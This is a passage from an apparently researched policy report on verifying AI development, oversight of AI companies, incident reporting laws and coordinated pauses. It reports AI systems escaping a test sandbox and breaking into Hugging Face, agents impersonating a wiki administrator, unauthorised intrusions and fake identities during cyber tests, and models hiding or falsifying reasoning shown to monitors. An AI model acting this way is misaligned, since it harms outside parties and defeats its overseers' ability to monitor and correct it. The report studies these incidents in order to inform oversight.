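| Chip registry | Missing chips and secret stocks | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | How many chips each owner has, and where |
| Data-centre inspection with meters | Tampering and large amounts of undeclared work | Visits have precedents in arms control, but suitable meters and methods of analysis need development | The layout of the site and patterns of use |
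| Checks of training records | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Still research, because developers may be able to fake records | Data, settings and the model itself, unless the check takes place on secured computers |
| Features built into chips | What code, data and model a chip used | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Very little if they work, possibly everything if they fail |
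| Interviews with staff | Any violation that the staff know about | Ready now | Whatever people let slip |

A chip registry is the basis for the other methods, because inspectors can't examine chips they don't know about. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so tracking new chips is practical. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run the draft permits.

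Inside a data centre, meters could compare the electricity that chips use with the amount their declared work should need. These estimates would have to be precise. If they were off by 5% at Colossus 2, about 55,000 H100-equivalents could be doing undeclared work, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. Baker and colleagues also consider devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. These could reveal more, but the best versions would require companies to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Accurate coverage might take one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. The owner would also need proof that none of them was a spying tool.

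An inspector can check a training record by rerunning random segments and seeing whether the results match. A full rerun would take as much computing as the original training. The developer won't want to hand over its data and model, so Baker and colleagues suggest using a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the room, which might be no more than "pass" or "fail".

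Features built into the chips could do much of this automatically. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and a secure area of the chip could run an inspector's test without revealing the model to the inspector or the test to the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is progress, but Anthropic was a willing partner, while a government determined to cheat would have its own engineers and unlimited access to the chips.

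The security record of such features is poor. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in comparable technology from Intel and AMD, and manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws after a sale. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some proposals would also make chips stop working without a valid licence. This would enforce a limit as well as check it, but whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues therefore mention rules requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

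Interviews need no new technology. Large AI projects employ many people, and it is hard for all of them to tell the same lie. Nobody knows how well interviews would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and rehearsed its answers. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed list to protect trade secrets. That list would be hard to negotiate. One of the most useful questions is whether the company has found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, since no meter can measure that, but few answers would help a competitor more.

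## What outsiders can learn from inside AI companies

Counting chips gives outsiders a rough idea of what a company could build. To learn what it has built, they depend on the company's own reports, evaluators the company lets in, reporting laws, government tests, and staff who disclose information.

### The gap between released and internal models

Most people can only try released models, which are no longer a good guide to the frontier. More than two dozen anonymous sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of the results are public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

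The size of the gap is harder to establish. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though less than between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. That suggests a modest gap, while Mills's sources described a large one in November. Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic was describing its models as of 15 July. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have more than doubled by late November.

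The same arithmetic converts a release delay into a rough gap in ability. If a company uses a model internally for six months before it releases anything as good, the time horizon of its best internal model is about 2^(6/3.6) = 3.2 times that of its best public model. A three-month delay gives a factor of 1.8. This assumes that internal models improve at the same pace as public ones.

An internal model can do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype it had never meant to release, had escaped from a test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how they found an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers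 to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

Internal models are also the ones that speed up a company's research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company's internal models stay hidden, the larger the lead it can gain by cheating on a slowdown.

Mills reports a debate, inside and outside the two companies, about whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. That would keep them away from criminals, but also from most of the researchers who test public models. Outsiders would then depend even more on these channels:

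| Channel | What it can reveal | Who learns it | How soon | Penalty for a false account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company risk reports | The company's view of its own models, including some internal ones | Anyone, apart from redacted parts | Often months after the events | Fines in some places, and possible claims by investors |
| Outside evaluators | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | The evaluators, and the public after redaction | Weeks or months after a report | None of its own, though evaluators can publicly disagree |
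| Reporting laws | Serious incidents and summaries of risk | Mostly officials | Between one and 15 days for incidents | Fines |
| Government tests | How a particular model behaves | The testing body, and sometimes the public | Before or after release | Usually none when testing is voluntary |
| Staff | Whatever they know | Managers, officials or reporters | At any time | Mostly a risk for the staff member |

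### Companies' own reports

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), its second of the year, on 14 August. The report covers unreleased models, describes how the company monitors their internal use, and lists weaknesses in its own argument, such as the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by Claude. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, as "low" instead of "very low".

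Such reports can be surprisingly candid. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that the company disclosed in one such report. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' chats. Outsiders would probably never have discovered this on their own, and they learned of it four months after it ended, too late to do anything about it.

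A company can also keep quiet about an incident. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. They impersonated an administrator by registering a nearly identical username containing a Cyrillic letter. The story became public in September, but according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier.

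Even a company that wants to disclose everything can miss incidents, and preparing evidence for outsiders can bring them to light. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

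### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented example of outside checking. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. After further exchanges, METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the report's public version.

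On 20 October METR published its review of the August report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July being low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report was more reassuring than the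 internal one, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to internal information.

The reviewers' main reason for agreeing also won't last. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, showing that a more capable model is safe requires a new argument. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic had much more capable models by November.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had company hardware, workspace and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

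Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In the next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

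The better access led to a more specific disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If an agreement had required a response at that threshold, the parties would first have disputed whether anyone had reached it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research in the August report. There can be good reasons to update a threshold, but when a company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, someone else needs to check both decisions.

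METR may not be the right body to do it. In September, before these reviews of the August report, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The companies METR evaluates also give it access to their models and credit for using them.

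The reviews answer part of this objection, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have called the company's report far from adequate. They don't answer the point about authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but an AI company, unlike a bank, can remove its evaluators.

More access wouldn't solve every problem either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make claims about risk that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and good results on a safety benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Accountants can audit a company because accounting rules define what each entry means, but AI safety has no such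 rules yet, so two honest evaluators could examine the same records and disagree.

### What the law requires

Evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, but a law can require an unwilling company to report. Amodei names three state laws that Anthropic supported, which he describes as transparency laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, which would help lawmakers write more precise rules later.

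California's law applies most fully to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public-records law.

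The main rules compare as follows. New York amended its act to follow California's closely.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Purely internal use** | Covered | Largely as in California | Mostly outside the rules, unless it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights |
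| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The deadlines are short enough to be useful, but they apply only if an event counts as an incident. In California, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the most alarming AI incidents of the year, injured nobody and began during a test, so lawyers could argue about whether California's law would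 require a company to report it.

The EU gets the earliest warning of the three. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which can be before training ends. But a company that never intends to sell a model or build a product on it can argue that the EU's rules don't apply.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith. The fine is too small to deter a frontier company. Anthropic has recently been spending $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue, which would be $1.5 billion on revenue of $50 billion. Even a fine that large has little effect if nobody can detect the lie. A company that sees a 1% chance of being caught would expect to lose $15 million,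 which may be less than it would gain by hiding a lead.

The state laws may not last. A leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic would override much state law on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges that the bill isn't clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

### Governments that test AI themselves

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should invest in their own permanent teams and tools for tracking what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They recommended starting with pilot projects. Monitoring would let officials spot a dangerous capability early, without waiting for a company or a scandal to reveal it.

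Britain has come fairly close to this. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, employs its own technical staff, though companies at first gave it access to their models voluntarily. In one of its tests, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left the internet connection on, as was normal in its cybersecurity tests at the time, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations.

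The institute published its findings on 4 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions, mostly by Mythos 5 but two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A government body had independently found worrying behaviour and told the public, much as Whittlestone and Clark had hoped. But its test had put outsiders at risk, and it no longer leaves the connection on by default.

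Governments still depend heavily on others to learn what happens inside AI companies. The institute's November letter to the prime minister included company figures and a METR estimate based on internal data. The European AI Office also receives technical help from METR. Testing one model for a few weeks is much easier than following everything a company's agents do.

US officials have restricted models as well as tested them. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, then restored it. OpenAI then had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials had determined that its capabilities were similar to those that led to the earlier restrictions. Nolan describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency.

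These cases show that a government can intervene quickly, but outsiders couldn't judge whether it was right to do so. The restrictions also kept the Remote Labor Index from finishing its evaluation of Fable 5, which left outsiders with less information. And a restriction on release doesn't necessarily limit what a company does with a model internally.

Amodei wants Congress to require third-party testing by a qualified evaluator for models above a compute threshold. The testers could be a government agency or private groups that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model's deployment if the tests showed unacceptable risks. This would give evaluators the authority that METR lacks. But keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, so tests meant to help monitor a race would need to start before a company uses a model for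 its own research.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

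1. **Internal controls:** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems.
2. **An internal checking team:** A team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator:** Someone independent of the company assesses the controls.
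4. **A committee of the board:** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed.

Because its first layer covers training, the accord applies to unreleased models, which the EU's rules don't clearly cover. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no consequences for breaking the promise, and that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and show even a critical report only to its directors.

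METR's expanded access at Anthropic, announced two weeks later, is the kind of outside check that the third layer calls for. But it did not result from the accord, because Amodei had already committed to it in an essay earlier in September. In that essay he also asked every frontier company to do the same.

### Staff who speak up

Employees can reveal things at any time that no formal report covers. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, February 2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who had resigned in protest or gone public with their worries. Much of what outsiders know about the strongest internal models in late 2026 comes from the people who spoke to Mills. Some of them said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. If they are right, an evaluator who tests a model with full access to its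 written reasoning could still be misled.

Accounts from AI company insiders are hard to check. Staff may see only part of a project or have a grievance, and a reporter who protects their identity can't publish the details that would let others test their claims. Two dozen sources are much better than one, though they may all have heard the same rumours.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report concerns, if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaks the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect employees who go to a reporter, or engineers whose jobs don't involve safety. An engineer who noticed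 a secret training run might therefore have less protection than safety staff who hadn't been told about it.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies object that outside checks could expose their secrets. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers", which is a concern about the race as well as about profits. If a report explained which methods had doubled the company's speed, competitors would copy them.

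Confidential reporting is the usual answer, and it partly works. METR could see the evidence and publish its conclusion without describing the methods, but everyone else would then have to trust one small organisation. Letting a second evaluator or a government institute examine the same redacted evidence would reduce that problem without telling competitors anything new. California's approach to published safety documents would also help, since a company that redacts them must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

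Security is a more serious concern. Each additional person with access to internal systems is someone a spy could bribe or a hacker could impersonate. METR's staff at Anthropic use company hardware, which should limit the danger, and evaluators often need transcripts and records more than a copy of the model. Six more people is also a small addition to a company with thousands of employees. The risk would grow if every government with an interest in AI wanted its own team inside every company.

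Cost is the weakest of the three objections, at least for the largest companies. If six evaluators cost $1 million each a year, the total would be about 0.015% of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure. Finding qualified evaluators is harder than paying them, because the same companies are trying to hire them.

AI can do some of the work instead. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. At a minute each, that would have taken one person more than 75 years of full-time work. But the search was partly meant to check whether Claude could be trusted, so an outside evaluator would need to reread a sample by hand or use a different company's model.

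## How companies could slow down together

An AI company's evaluators may discover that a model is dangerous, but if the company pauses alone, its rivals gain ground, and they may be only weeks from building something similar. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how one company's bad test result could lead all the companies to pause.

### From a failed test to a shared pause

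The plan has five steps:

1. **Test:** Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. **Pause:** If a model shows such an ability, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. **Notify:** The other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
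4. **Investigate:** The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. **Resume:** Work restarts once the models meet a safety threshold, which should probably be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities. But Alaga and Schuett don't set a danger threshold or define which models count as "similar". A narrow definition would let every rival carry on, because no two companies build quite the same model. If the definition is too broad, one company's mistake could stop the whole industry.

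The pause also has to cover research into better algorithms. Otherwise developers could keep improving their methods, and AI capabilities could jump when the pause ends. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a training run just after a six-month pause would match one that used about 1.7 times as much compute just before it.

OpenAI carried out part of this sequence alone in July 2026. After its models attacked Hugging Face, it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it, as Nolan reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. No other company had agreed to act in response.

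Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of their plan:

| Version | Who runs the tests | What holds developers to the pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Money or prestige may matter more |
| Contract among developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual fines | A company can pay the fine and carry on |
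| Shared auditor | One auditor for every company | The auditor, which also decides when work resumes | Companies may not trust one body with so much power |
| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

"Coordinated Pausing" (2023) argues that a shared auditor is the best compromise between what would work and what companies might accept, though it favours a legal requirement eventually. The paper identified only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, since renamed METR. METR now has staff inside Anthropic, but it has no power to make any company pause.

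### Promises with a way out

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This goes further than a pause because it would end the race between the two developers. But OpenAI would judge the rival's values and chances of success, and work out the details case by case. By late 2026, some people in the industry thought AGI had arrived and Anthropic's best public model ranked ahead of OpenAI's, but the two companies were still rivals.

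The companies' safety frameworks have more specific triggers. Nolan reports that OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its "Critical" risk level until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July.

Some of these frameworks also contain competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if others go ahead without them. Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned more generally in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others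 adopted similar ones.

Anthropic changed its position the most. Its original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. A later version allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to hold back even if competitors did not, and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

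A decent argument for such clauses is that if a reckless rival has already created a danger, a careful company may give up a lot by waiting and prevent very little harm. A promise that depends on others can also support cooperation, as it does in a stag hunt. But under Alaga and Schuett's plan for coordinated pausing, a danger at one company makes all of them stop, whereas a competitor clause lets companies loosen their own rules when a rival is careless. Each company also decides for itself whether its rival has been careless enough to justify this.

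### The letter of 28 July 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. On 28 July employees of several companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

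A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Published totals differ because people kept signing. The count had reached 1,224 a day later, when thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. By one early tally, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. xAI was notably absent.

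Besides Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, the signatories included Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. But in its endorsement, OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

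Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the letter badly understated the danger. thezvi agrees that it is soft but thinks a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatories. That is probably right, but it also means the letter shows only limited agreement. More than a thousand insiders want a working way to slow AI development, but they haven't agreed on when to use it.

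### What the companies agreed in the autumn

Calls for an actual slowdown came within weeks. On 3 September, five sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wanted the companies to negotiate the framework together and third parties to be able to verify it. The sponsors still wanted legislation, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

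*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He warned that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, and worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He had previously looked for a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to authoritarian governments, but now thought the risks required more caution. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists his three steps:

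1. Companies give outside evaluators a place inside their organisations.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to bring authoritarian ones into a global effort.

Two of his main rivals agreed almost at once. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Altman as saying "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, as saying "Dario is right". Altman also said he would commit to similar outside oversight. In July, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already called for a body to review models before launch. President Trump was less receptive. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and complained of "very negative forces" raising fears about things that wouldn't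 happen.

Anthropic has since carried out the first step by giving METR's staff access to its internal systems. The second is only half done. The White House Accord provides for audits and regular meetings on standards but doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, and as of early December Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't agreed on when both would have to slow down.

### Why audits alone may not slow a race

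Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the Accord and concluded that it wouldn't slow them down. He starts by explaining how much safer another month of delay must make the world before a company will accept it.

If the three companies decided together, they would accept another month if it lowered the total hazard by 0.25%, enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company racing on its own requires

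Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, here three, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning, here 0.075. π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain, here 0.5. The first term is 0.75%, because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The second term is 7.5%, the value of taking the prize from the other two companies. Together they come to about 8.3%, so a racing company turns down any month of delay that lowers the hazard by less than that. This threshold is 33 times the joint standard.

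The Accord leaves every number in that formula unchanged. Its audits could still make companies spend more on safety, but in the model they respond by racing harder:

| Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe if companies race | Chance under a common limit on capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 6% |
| 25% | 54% | 4% |

In the second row, racing companies put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers. Safety spending still helps, but much less than a shared limit on speed. The best common rule that delays the end of the race by a year or less cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

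One company can't achieve this alone. If it cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

Gan's formula for who wins the prize also suggests how large a fine a pausing contract would need. If three companies are level and one secretly ignores a three-month pause, its chance of winning rises from 33.3% to about 38.5%. With a prize of $1 trillion, that increase is worth about $52 billion. A company might accept a smaller fine in exchange for the head start.

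All these figures depend on Gan's assumptions about danger and the strength of the contest, which nobody has measured. His point about the Accord depends on them less, because an agreement that doesn't mention speed gives companies no direct reason to slow down.

### Making the prize smaller

Another way to slow the race is to make winning less valuable. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI. Companies owe nothing unless they earn such profits, so signing costs little at first.

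Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the 2013 race model. Enmity, e, measures how bad a company thinks a rival's success would be, compared with a disaster. If the winner donates a share τ of the prize, companies behave as if their enmity were only

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

Here d measures how little a company values the donation. At d = 0, it values the donated money as much as its own winnings, and at d = 1, it considers the donation no better than a disaster.

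Take two companies that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5, µ = 2 and d = 0.2. On a scale where a safe win is worth 1, the formulas give:

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 3% | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both companies do best by pledging everything, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money. Pledging everything is better than having no clause as long as d is below about 0.42. The clause also becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous.

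In Gan's model, the risk from racing falls from 75% to 49% if the prize makes up 25% of what the companies stand to gain instead of 50%.

The clause may be hard to enforce, because a company that controls AGI might be powerful enough to obstruct any lawsuit over the promised money. Every company can gain by signing before anyone knows who is ahead, but one that already has a safe lead would only lose. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only after every competitor has signed, which protects those who sign first but lets a single company block it. The donation also shares only money, and some of the people in this race may care more about power or prestige.

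### When voluntary promises hold

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the earlier model in which developers play SAFE or UNSAFE. Two developers can first promise each other to play SAFE, and the promise counts only if both make it. A developer that breaks the promise faces a penalty, while one that refuses to make it can take risks without penalty.

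When the risk of a setback is low, most simulated developers refuse to sign an agreement and take risks, which is better for them as a group. When the risk is high, most play SAFE without an agreement. In much of the dilemma zone in between, the most successful developers sign, keep their word and punish signers who break theirs. Because developers are free to refuse, the regulator doesn't need to know the exact risk. By contrast, a penalty for all unsafe work can suppress useful work when the risk is low.

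The penalty has to slow the cheat more than the developer that imposes it. A developer moves at speed 1.5 if it plays UNSAFE and at speed 1 if it plays SAFE. In one case, the penalty slows the cheat by 1, to 0.5, and the honest developer by 0.3, to 0.7, so the honest developer is now faster. If punishing slows the honest developer by 1, it stops, and some cheats survive in the population. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, though a weaker penalty that only slows the cheat to speed 1 works less well.

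The Accord sets no penalties, so its signatories can promise safety and then cheat at little risk. Copying the model exactly would be unwise, however, because its successful signatories play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses to sign. That puts useful pressure on the refusers when a reckless developer loses only its own earnings, but it would be a terrible policy if a disaster could hit everyone.

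### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to delay better products looks a lot like what competition law exists to prevent. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act is similar. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they aren't experts in this area of law, warn that US courts may reject the defence that an anticompetitive deal serves the public.

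The second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, is therefore the most exposed. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, says that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise concerns.

Alaga and Schuett suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk. Companies could each commit to pausing without discussing it with one another, or a shared auditor could tell them about a failed test so that they never exchange sensitive information. They should also avoid deals on price or output and not retaliate against companies that stay out. Separate commitments may be the safest legally, but they give each company the least assurance that the others will pause.

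US law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance on qualifying joint ventures and standards work, under which officials weigh a project's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Nobody knows whether a limit on AI research would qualify. Congress could settle the question with a narrow exemption or by requiring the pause itself. Companies that obey a regulator don't need a private agreement, so competition law, a serious obstacle to a secret deal among chief executives, is a much smaller obstacle to a public rule.

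### Companies outside the deal and open-weight models

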